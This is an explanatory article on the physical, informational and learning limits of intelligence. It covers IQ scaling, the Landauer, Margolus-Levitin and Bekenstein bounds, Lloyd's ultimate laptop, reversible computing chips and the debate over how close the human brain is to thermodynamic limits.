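# Physical and algorithmic limits of intelligence: how far above human cognition learning systems could go

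## What would a limit on intelligence be a limit on?

The limits of intelligence are the bounds that physics, mathematics and the tasks set on how well any system can learn, reason and act, whether the system is a brain, a computer or a research institute. Human intelligence lies below those bounds, but how far below is an open question. People who argue about it often address different questions. Some are asking how much a machine could calculate, others how much it could find out, and others whether intelligence would help with the task at all.

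### Where the question came from

Hans Bremermann and I. J. Good opened the subject in the 1960s. Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist at Berkeley, used basic physics to calculate how fast any piece of matter could process information, whatever its design. This was a limit on computation rather than on minds. In 1965 Good, a statistician and former colleague of Alan Turing, asked what would happen once a machine could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. His argument gave no indication of where the improvement would stop.

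The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the third chapter, he holds that nobody knows how intelligent a biological or artificial mind can get, but that artificial minds can certainly become much more intelligent than biological ones.

The limit on intelligence matters because forecasts of the long-term future depend on how high it is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, notes that discussions sometimes assume such a process would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. A process that stopped much lower would leave a very different kind of system in charge, and two such processes might stop at different levels.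 The stakes are large. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spreading through space could eventually draw on at least 10^85 computing operations (a 1 followed by 85 zeros), enough to emulate 10^58 human lives.

However, this reasoning leaves a gap between intelligence and power. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) argued that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of the book quoted by the reading group, replied that a much larger growth in brains came before humans appeared and brought no comparable power. He suggested that a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse. A limit on intelligence therefore need not be reached at the same point as a limit on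 what intelligence can accomplish.

### Intelligence has no unit

In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, described a 30-year vision in which a computer brain would have an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average person (Fortune, 2017). That number is meaningless because IQ tests rank people against other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and scale the scores so that one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. On that scale, the best scorer among eight billion people would get about 195. A score of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average, and finding one person who ranked that high would take a population of more than 10^94,000 people, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The score is also meaningless under the older formula, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100,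 because a ten-year-old would need a mental age of 1,000.

IQ scores do not carry over to machines either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that success at IQ puzzles may correlate with wider abilities in people, but that this is a fact only about humans. Language models already score above the human average on such tests, but that alone does not prove that they match people in general.

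Even if everyone agreed on a ranking of all minds, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. Ord illustrates this with Elo ratings in chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every five years therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in strength, and both descriptions are correct. The meaning of "twice as intelligent" likewise depends on the scale used.

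Whether a system's progress appears to have a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord compares two measures of reliability, the percentage of answers a system gets right and the average time it runs before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes altogether, the percentage reaches its limit of 100, while the average time goes to infinity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence is a single quantity. They define it as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Possible goals and environments are very numerous, and a mind can be strong in some and hopeless in others. People see well in cluttered rooms and pick up languages as children, yet their working memory is tiny and they cannot sense an electric field in water. To reduce such a profile to one number, somebody has to decide how much each task counts.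 One weighting might give a system a score of 3.56, and another, about as reasonable, would give it a quite different score.

This seems right, and it rules out a single maximum level of intelligence, but it still allows some comparisons and limits. If one system beats another at every task, no choice of weights can reverse the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently from brains. That is a separate prediction about engineering, because having many dimensions does not prevent one system from leading on all of them. A limit on something specific, such as the energy a calculation uses or the share of forecasts that come true, has well-defined units.

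Two working definitions of intelligence are in common use, and they have different ceilings. The first is performance averaged over a very wide range of tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) draw on the best-known formal version, the Legg-Hutter measure, in *From AGI to ASI*, a study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The measure gives simpler tasks more weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the choice of such a weighting arbitrary, but it yields a definite number. The second definition, proposed by the computer scientist François Chollet, is efficiency in gaining new skills, meaning how much ability a system gets out of a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. If two chess programs are equally strong, one that practised on ten thousand games is far more efficient than one that practised on ten million. More data and bigger computers can keep raising performance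 without making a system any better at learning.

### Three limits and tomorrow's rain

The word "limit" needs as much care as the word "intelligence". Consider the question of whether it will rain tomorrow in a particular town.

Weather services forecast tomorrow's weather largely by calculation. They divide the air into boxes, put in today's measurements and work out step by step how heat, wind and moisture pass from box to box. Smaller boxes allow them to forecast smaller storms. But halving the length, width and height of every box makes eight times as many boxes, and the time steps have to be halved too, so the work grows about sixteenfold. The calculation also has to finish in time for the forecast to be useful. The **compute limit** is the most computation that physics allows a machine of any design to do with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. *Natural Intelligence*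 (2025) gives the two basic constraints behind this limit. A physical system can store only as much information as its maximum entropy (roughly, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it could be in), and the available energy determines how quickly it can change a stored value.

The compute limit comes with a few units:

- A *bit* is the smallest amount of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ten bits are enough to pick out one item among 1,024.
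- A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. It is the usual unit for counting the arithmetic that AI systems do.
- A *joule* is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple by one metre. One joule per second is one watt.
- An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of a thousand.

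The last of these, effective compute, is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has been growing roughly tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion.

Calculation alone will not predict the rain, because the equations leave out processes that nobody can compute in full, such as the formation of every droplet in a cloud. Forecasters have to learn some of the rules from past weather. Suppose the town's records contain a dozen storms of the rare kind that floods its streets. If two rules fit all twelve equally well but give different predictions for the thirteenth, no amount of thinking about the records will show which rule is right. Background knowledge might, if physics makes one of them much less plausible. The **learning limit** is the most that any learner could infer from given data and prior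 knowledge. A faster computer would not change this limit. More data would raise it, but forecasters have to wait for the next such storm.

Even a forecaster with flawless rules and unlimited computation would sometimes be wrong, because air is chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow. A temperature difference too small for today's instruments to register can determine whether a shower falls on the town a day later or ten kilometres to the east. The best possible forecast is therefore a probability, say 70 per cent, and on some days the likelier outcome will not happen. The **task limit** is the best performance that anyone or anything could achieve on a task. The *irreducible error* is the error that remains when a forecaster has used all the available information perfectly. Better instruments would lower it, but only by changing the task into one with more information. Ord counts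 chaotic systems among the things that would defeat even an optimal reasoner, along with games in which one side starts at a hopeless disadvantage.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three limits interact. Suppose that chaos limits any forecaster to 95 correct forecasts in 100, that the available records and background knowledge would support 92, and that the calculations anyone can finish before morning support 88. More computation could raise the score from 88 to 92. Going above 92 would require new data, and neither data nor computation could raise the score above 95. Computers may therefore have enormous room to grow without tomorrow's forecast getting much better.

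Real systems may also stop short of all three limits. Ord lists several lower ceilings: the best possible silicon chip may fall far below what physics permits, the best possible neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI) may waste much of the computation it gets, and a self-improving AI may stop improving because of flaws in the system it started from. These ceilings are specific to a technology, so a different one could get past them.

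### Faster, more numerous, or better

The phrase "far above human cognition" is also ambiguous. Bostrom's book distinguishes speed superintelligence, which does what a person can do but much faster, from collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller minds working together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. *Superintelligence 5* compares these to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

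Computation can be used to make one thinker faster or to run more thinkers, and the two are not interchangeable. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. More people help when the work splits into parts, but keeping each other informed takes effort. The reading group's notes conclude that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable crowd could do, at least as well, provided that it can also vary its approach as a crowd of different people would. Genewein and colleagues stress that a copy of an AI system can include everything the original has learned, which gives machines an unusual advantage in numbers. Faster thinking doesn't speed up the outside world, so a forecaster who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait until tomorrow to find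 out whether it rained.

Quality is the hardest of the three to measure, and nobody has a good account of what it would mean to multiply it by ten. Its importance shows up indirectly in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of research as a large set of tasks. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. A number σ, between 0 and 1, describes how easily extra effort on one task makes up for too little on another. If L is the amount of human labour, then research capacity with *unlimited* effective compute levels off at

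L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If σ = 0.5, for example, and AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, even infinitely many copies running at any speed raise capacity to only 100 times what the people could manage alone. If AI can do 99 per cent, the ceiling is 10,000 times. Learning to do nine more tasks in every hundred therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of 100, which no number of extra copies could do. This result assumes that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without bound, and adding copies can increase capacity much further.

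## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

Several laws of physics limit computation, and each limits something different. One sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off. Others concern the energy it contains, the space it fills and the time a signal takes to cross it. A computer could in principle contain plenty of energy and give off very little of it as heat, just as a heavy pendulum loses very little of its energy on each swing.

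### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit of information it erases. This minimum, the **Landauer limit**, is

kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, or 27 °C, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

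Erasing information produces heat because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1 before. The difference between the two cases must still exist somewhere. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the standard paper on the subject, that if the information passes into another readable bit, the computer has only moved it. Otherwise it passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

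Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases information. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives the example that once a computer has replaced 2 and 2 with 4, nobody can tell from the 4 whether the original numbers were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. Even a circuit as small as an AND gate erases information. It outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so three of the four possible inputs give the same output. If all four inputs are equally likely, two bits of information go in and about 0.8 come out, and the gate has to release heat for the 1.2 bits it erases.

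Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, so physics sets no minimum on the heat it produces. Lloyd explains that this is why John von Neumann was wrong to guess, in the 1950s, that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy it must use, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the gain. Lower temperatures reduce total energy use only where the surroundings are already cold, as in deep space. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy. At that temperature the minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to pump each joule of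 heat back up to room temperature, and real refrigerators use more. Amir notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

To flip a bit, a physical system has to pass from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. In the 1990s Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for this. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds, so it can perform at most

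2E / πħ

operations per second. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule seconds, and E counts energy above the lowest level the system can have.

Energy limits the rate of computation because it limits how fast a quantum state can change. Any state that changes is a combination of states with different energies, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. The combination becomes distinguishable from its earlier state only when these oscillations have moved far enough out of phase, which takes longer when there is less energy. One joule allows at most about 6 × 10^33 operations per second.

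The **Margolus-Levitin bound** applies to every computer design. If an engineer divides the same energy among a million gates, each gate runs a million times slower, and the total number of operations per second stays the same. Lloyd adds that operations that cycle through many states, instead of switching between two, run at half the rate.

The computer doesn't have to use this energy up. In principle, a gate can take it from a battery, flip a bit and return it. Existing quantum computers that store bits in the magnetism of atomic nuclei already work at the bound, with each bit flipping as fast as its energy permits. They are still slow, because that energy is tiny.

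**Bremermann's limit** is an earlier bound of the same kind. In its usual form, it allows a mass m to process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is 2πħ. For a kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second, exactly a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin figure. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because Bremermann was calculating the minimum energy needed to communicate a bit. Lloyd reports that critics faulted his derivation for misreading the quantum uncertainty principle for energy and time, which limits how fast a state with a given spread of energies can change into a different one, not how fast an energy can be measured. The Margolus-Levitin bound is better to use because its derivation is sounder.

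### How much fits in a region, and how long a signal takes to cross it

A computer also needs memory. The **Bekenstein bound**, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981, says that a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. The energy includes the energy equivalent of all the mass inside.

Bekenstein's argument considers what happens when a box full of information is lowered into a black hole. The box's entropy, which measures how much information it could hold, disappears from the outside world. The black hole gains energy and grows, which raises its own entropy, because a black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area. Bekenstein calculated the smallest possible growth. If the box had held more information than the bound allows, that growth could have added less entropy than the box took with it. Total entropy would then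 have fallen, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out. The argument assumes that the second law applies to black holes and that the box's own gravity is weak.

For one kilogram in a ball ten centimetres across, the Bekenstein bound is about 10^42 bits. Black holes reach their own bound exactly, but every other system of that size that anyone can describe falls far below its bound.

The speed of light, c, limits how well a large computer can act as one machine. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R. That is a third of a nanosecond for a ball ten centimetres wide, 0.04 seconds for a computer the size of the Earth and 17 minutes for one as wide as the Earth's orbit. A processor taking a billion steps per second would take about 40 million steps before a message arrived from the far side of an Earth-sized machine.

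This matters little for work that splits into independent pieces. But any decision that depends on information from every part of the machine takes at least as long as a signal needs to cross it. A very large computer could do an enormous amount of work in total and still take longer than a person to reach such a decision. It would be closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his speed superintelligence.

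### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these bounds to ask what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if it were limited only by the laws of physics. He called it the "ultimate laptop".

The maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer depends on its energy. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9.0 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second under the Margolus-Levitin formula. When Lloyd made this calculation, laptops ran at about 10^10 operations per second. If computers doubled in speed every two years, closing that gap of forty orders of magnitude would take 250 years, and Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the doubling would continue for so long.

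To estimate the memory, Lloyd treated the litre as full of radiation and calculated its entropy. With that much energy in a litre, the radiation would have a temperature of 590 million kelvins and could store about 2 × 10^31 bits. This figure is rough because nobody knows all the types of particle that might exist at such energies, but multiplying the number of types by 10,000 would only multiply the memory by ten.

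Each bit could flip more than 10^19 times a second. Light would need a third of a nanosecond to cross the litre, so a typical bit would flip about ten billion times before a signal arrived from the other side. Even this small computer would therefore behave like a huge number of processors working separately.

Compressing the one-kilogram computer would shorten its communication delays. The smallest it could get is a black hole about 10^-27 metres across. Its speed would stay at 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, its memory would shrink to about 4 × 10^16 bits, and any two bits could exchange signals in about the time of one operation. But a black hole this small would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Lloyd leaves open whether anyone could program a black hole.

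Nothing that anyone could build would come near the performance of the ultimate laptop. One main reason is that the ultimate laptop has to turn all of its matter into energy. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary laptop is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computing. Releasing it would produce something like a thermonuclear explosion, and the computer would have to contain that explosion and control every particle in it so that together they run a program.

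The second reason is that any computer makes errors and has to get rid of the resulting randomness as heat. Lloyd calculated how fast a one-litre computer could radiate information from its surface, and found that it would overheat if it got more than about one operation in ten billion wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's total output. He concluded that such a machine would have to run well below its maximum speed.

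Lloyd also estimated the speed of a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could flip about 10^15 times a second, for a total of about 10^40 operations per second. That is ten orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop but still far beyond any real machine.

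The ordinary-matter version also has serious problems. Reading a memory of just 10^23 bits through a single connection, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years. Heat is a bigger problem. If each of the 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The computer could therefore work only if almost none of its operations erased a bit.

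### Energy budgets from 20 watts to a star

Today's computers erase bits as they run, so the Landauer limit restricts how much they can compute with a given amount of energy. At 300 kelvins, one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. The table shows the maximum number of erasures per second for three amounts of power.

| Source of power | Power | Most bit erasures per second at 300 kelvins |
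|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 7 × 10^21 |
| Large data centre (assumed size) | 1 gigawatt, or 10^9 watts | 3.5 × 10^29 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 watts | 1.3 × 10^47 |

These figures are generous upper limits. They assume that all the power goes into erasing bits, with none used to move data or run pumps and fans. They also assume that the computer erases bits slowly, because fast erasure releases more heat. An ordinary chip overwrites many bits during a single multiplication, so it performs far fewer FLOPs than erasures.

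A machine that absorbed all of the Sun's light, as in the last row, would also have to radiate the same power back into space. A surface at 300 kelvins radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so the machine would need an outer surface of about 8 × 10^23 square metres. A sphere of that area around the Sun would have a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and light would take nearly half an hour to cross it.

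Cooling the sphere to 30 kelvins would allow ten times as many erasures for the same power, but signals would take longer to cross it. At a tenth of the temperature, each square metre would radiate one ten-thousandth as much heat, so the sphere would have to be 100 times wider to radiate the same power. A signal would then take two days to cross it.

The Sun's budget is about 4,000 times smaller than the speed of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. The two figures are compatible because Lloyd calculated his from the energy inside the computer and assumed that almost none of its operations erase information.

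### Computing without erasing

A computer that never erased a bit would avoid the minimum heat that Landauer's principle requires for each erasure. Landauer considered this idea but gave up on it because the computer would have to record every step, and the records would soon fill its memory.

In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to compute without erasing information, called *reversible computing*, which Quanta Magazine describes. The computer runs the calculation forward, copies the answer and then runs the calculation backward. This turns the records of the intermediate steps back into blank memory without erasing them. The computer ends with the original input, the answer and a clean workspace.

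Reversible computing needs gates that can run backward. A Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The first two bits come out unchanged, so a second pass through the gate restores the original state.

Reversible computing takes more memory and time than ordinary computing. The Toffoli gate produces three outputs where an AND gate produces one. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, lists the overheads as extra lines, leftover outputs and the work of un-computing them. Bennett's original method also takes twice as long as an ordinary calculation. In 1989 he showed how to trade time against memory. For instance, a program can clean up after each stretch of a long calculation, which keeps the records short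 but means repeating some of the work. Other researchers have since reduced both the memory and the time required.

Electrical resistance is the reason that saving energy requires running more slowly. Current heats the wires it flows through, and heats them more when the voltage changes quickly. An ordinary chip loses the energy ½CV² each time it switches a wire, where V is the voltage and C is the wire's capacitance, its ability to hold charge. An *adiabatic* circuit changes the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the power supply. The heat from each operation is then roughly proportional to speed, so halving the speed roughly halves the heat.

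FirstPrinciples gives an example from Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing. Halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, because the chip performs half as many operations per second and each releases half the heat. Two such chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip using half the power. Similarly, doing the same work with a thousandth of the power would take a thousand times as many chips, each running a thousand times slower. This suits AI, where many processors can work on parts of a calculation at once. It doesn't help with a long chain of steps that each depend on the last, because the chain would take a thousand times as long.

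A circuit can recover its charge only if it also un-computes its state. *RENESIS* notes that if the circuit discards a bit instead, it loses the full switching energy, which in real circuits is far more than kT ln 2. So the design has to be both adiabatic and reversible.

Correcting errors takes energy however slowly a computer runs. To correct a flipped bit, the computer has to identify it and then erase that information, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat each time. The minimum energy use of a reversible computer therefore depends on how many errors it corrects rather than how many operations it performs. Suppose that one operation in ten billion goes wrong and that nothing else in the machine gives off heat. At 300 kelvins, 20 watts would then be enough for 7 × 10^31 operations per second, ten billion times as many as if every operation erased a bit.

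### What reversible chips have shown so far

Engineers have been building reversible chips since the 1990s. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. He suggests that repeatedly funding the same milestone may be an "infinite loop".

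The most advanced result comes from Vaire's test chip, Ice River. According to Kahn (May 2025), Vaire said its technology could halve the electricity used by many computations, but nobody had independently verified the claim. In eeNews Europe's coverage, expectations for the chip still rested on simulation, and Earley said the team had deliberately kept the logic simple, with little more than adders and circuits that shift bits along a line.

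The measured saving was smaller. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Ice River used about 30 per cent less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. If the factor is an ordinary circuit's energy use divided by the reversible circuit's, 1.41 means a saving of 29 per cent, consistent with the Science News figure.

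Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, told Science News that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip energy-recycling power supply, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy alone. DeBenedictis, who runs a different company, said that Vaire had come much closer than anyone else to a useful reversible chip. But a 30 per cent saving cuts energy use by a factor of only 1.4, and the case for reversible computing depends on savings of many orders of magnitude. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described Vaire's component as promising but in need of further demonstrators.

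DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle to reversible computing has been the coil that stores energy between operations. Ordinary coils lose too much energy on each cycle. He proposes superconducting coils, which take up less space because they store energy in the motion of electrons instead of in a magnetic field. By his calculations, a single layer could power a reversible version of Horse Ridge, a small chip that controls quantum computers at about −269 °C, while a leading AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. If he is right, small cold circuits will benefit long before AI data centres do.

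### The heat cost of learning

Physics also limits how much a machine can learn with a given amount of energy. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, derive a bound on the heat a learner must release for each bit of structure it learns. Structure means the hidden facts that generate the data, such as the rules behind a town's weather rather than the daily readings. They measure how much structure the learner has learned by how much more information its memory holds about those facts than before.

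The derivation has three steps:

1. An earlier result in thermodynamics limits how much information a learner can absorb about its data. Every bit it absorbs has to be matched by at least k ln 2 of entropy, either in the learner's own memory or as heat in the surroundings.
2. The learner meets the hidden facts only through the data. It therefore can't gain more information about the facts than it has absorbed about the data.
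3. A learner that keeps reusing the same memory cannot go on increasing the entropy of that memory forever. Over many rounds the change averages out to zero, and all the entropy has to leave as heat.

It follows that a learner which releases Q joules of heat gains at most

Q / (kT ln 2)

bits of structure. At 300 kelvins that is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, the Landauer limit turned upside down. The proof assumes a constant temperature and a learner and data stream that never change at exactly the same instant.

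The third step matters most, because the bound fails if the learner gets blank memory without using energy to produce it. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this with an example. A row of memory bits, all set to 0, is paired with a row of unknown bits in the environment. The learner flips each memory bit whose partner is 1, which leaves a perfect copy in memory. Every step is reversible, so a machine that worked slowly enough could make the copy while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

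The bound holds once we count the energy needed to blank the memory. Its bits had to be set to 0, and resetting used memory takes at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. The same applies to Bennett's method, which needs blank memory to copy the answer into.

Acting on the world counts toward the same limit. Takahashi and Hayashi suggest that the bits a machine learns plus the bits of control it exerts over its surroundings total less than roughly Q / (kT ln 2). They present this as a benchmark under simplifying assumptions, not as a universal law.

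In practice, learning takes far more energy than the bound requires. Learning a trillion bytes of pure structure, or 8 × 10^12 bits, would take at least 23 billionths of a joule at room temperature. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family trained on the same text. The larger model can compress a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into about 450 million fewer bits than the smaller one, and they estimate that training it took 4.4 billion more joules. That is a gain of about 0.1 bits per extra joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the maximum the bound allows.

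That comparison is only loosely meaningful. A test on ten billion tokens would have given ten times as many bits for the same training, so the 0.1 depends partly on the length of the test. The two figures also measure different things, since the bound covers only the structure that a learner ends up with. To find that structure, the learner may have to try out and discard a huge number of wrong hypotheses, and unless it does so reversibly, erasing each one from memory also releases heat.

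## How close is the human brain to those limits?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Its nerve cells, or *neurons*, signal to one another across junctions called *synapses*. A neuron that receives enough input sends a brief electrical pulse, a *spike*, down a long fibre called an *axon*. The synapses at the far end then release chemicals that make the next neurons more or less likely to fire.

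A simple way to estimate the brain's efficiency is to divide its power by the number of signals it sends per second. An adult brain has a few hundred trillion synapses, and a typical one passes on a spike about once a second, so the brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At a power of about 20 watts, each event uses between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-13 joules. The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so each event uses roughly 7 million to 70 million times that amount.

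This estimate of the brain's distance from the physical limit is right if a synaptic event does no more than erase one bit. But one event might be equivalent to many logic operations, which would put the brain much closer to the limit.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Nobody can count the brain's operations directly, because neurons don't work in FLOPs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked instead how many FLOPs per second would be enough for a computer to do every task a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating the answer:

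- Work out what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
- Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain.
- Use the brain's energy supply and the Landauer limit to calculate a maximum.
- Use the rate at which information moves around the brain as a guide to how much computing it does.

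Carlsmith got his preferred range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second, by modelling the brain's mechanisms. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary widely because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. The total is 10^13 FLOPs per second if 10^13 spikes reach synapses each second and each needs a single FLOP, but 10^17 if there are 10^15 spikes and each needs 100 FLOPs because the details of its timing and chemistry affect what the brain does. Some recent models of neurons in the retina suggest higher numbers, but Carlsmith considered them weak evidence, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

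The energy method gives only a very loose maximum of 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, the most that 20 watts can power. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan compare this to using the world's population as a maximum for the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. Kaplan still found the maximum useful for countering the views that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would require simulating its biology in detail.

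As a commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) pointed out, Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. None of these figures measures how much computation the brain itself performs. A program that solved the same problems in a different way might need far less. A real computer would also need enough memory. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store his brain simulation's 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

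### The case that the brain is near a practical limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has estimated that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued that Yudkowsky used the wrong limit. According to Cannell, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that any conventional computer could do with the same energy. Hardware that matched the brain could still improve enormously if Yudkowsky is right, but most of the possible improvement would already have happened if Cannell is.

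Cannell uses "conventional computer" to mean one that turns the energy used to represent each bit into heat when it erases the bit. Brains and all commercial chips work this way. His summary in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), the announcement of a contest to test his claims, excludes reversible computers because he considers them much larger and slower. His argument has three main premises.

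**Reliable bits need more energy than the minimum.** Random thermal motion can flip a bit. If the energy protecting it is E, Cannell puts the chance of an error at about e^(−E/kT). When E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, and the bit is useless. A computer that performs billions of operations per second needs an E of about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

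**Precise multiplication at a synapse takes many particles.** Cannell compares a synapse to a connection in an artificial neural network. It stores the connection's strength as a number, multiplies the incoming signal by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. A synapse does this with a noisy current of charged particles. With N particles, random variation is roughly √N, so the current can represent about √N distinguishable levels. Eight bits of precision means 256 levels, which takes 256², or about 65,000, particles. At 0.1 electronvolts each, one multiplication uses about 6,500 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 watt.

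**Wires use most of the energy.** Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along by copying it. If each copy uses about an electronvolt, sending a bit one millimetre takes around 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), or perhaps 10 with low voltages and error correction. He estimates that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring carrying ten bits per second, which comes to about one watt.

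On these assumptions, a conventional computer would need one or two watts to do the brain's work. Cannell estimates that the brain has about 10 watts available for computing, so the gap shrinks from a factor of many millions to a factor of about 5 to 10.

### The objections, and which premise carries the result

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), DaemonicSigil, another LessWrong writer, disputed all three premises. The first objection is that although a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replied that conventional machines recover none of the energy, and that kT ln 2 applies only to infinitely slow erasure or to bits that are wrong half the time. He is right about existing machines and about speed. But DaemonicSigil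 is right about reliability, because a machine that erases slowly enough can make very few errors and still release little more heat than kT ln 2.

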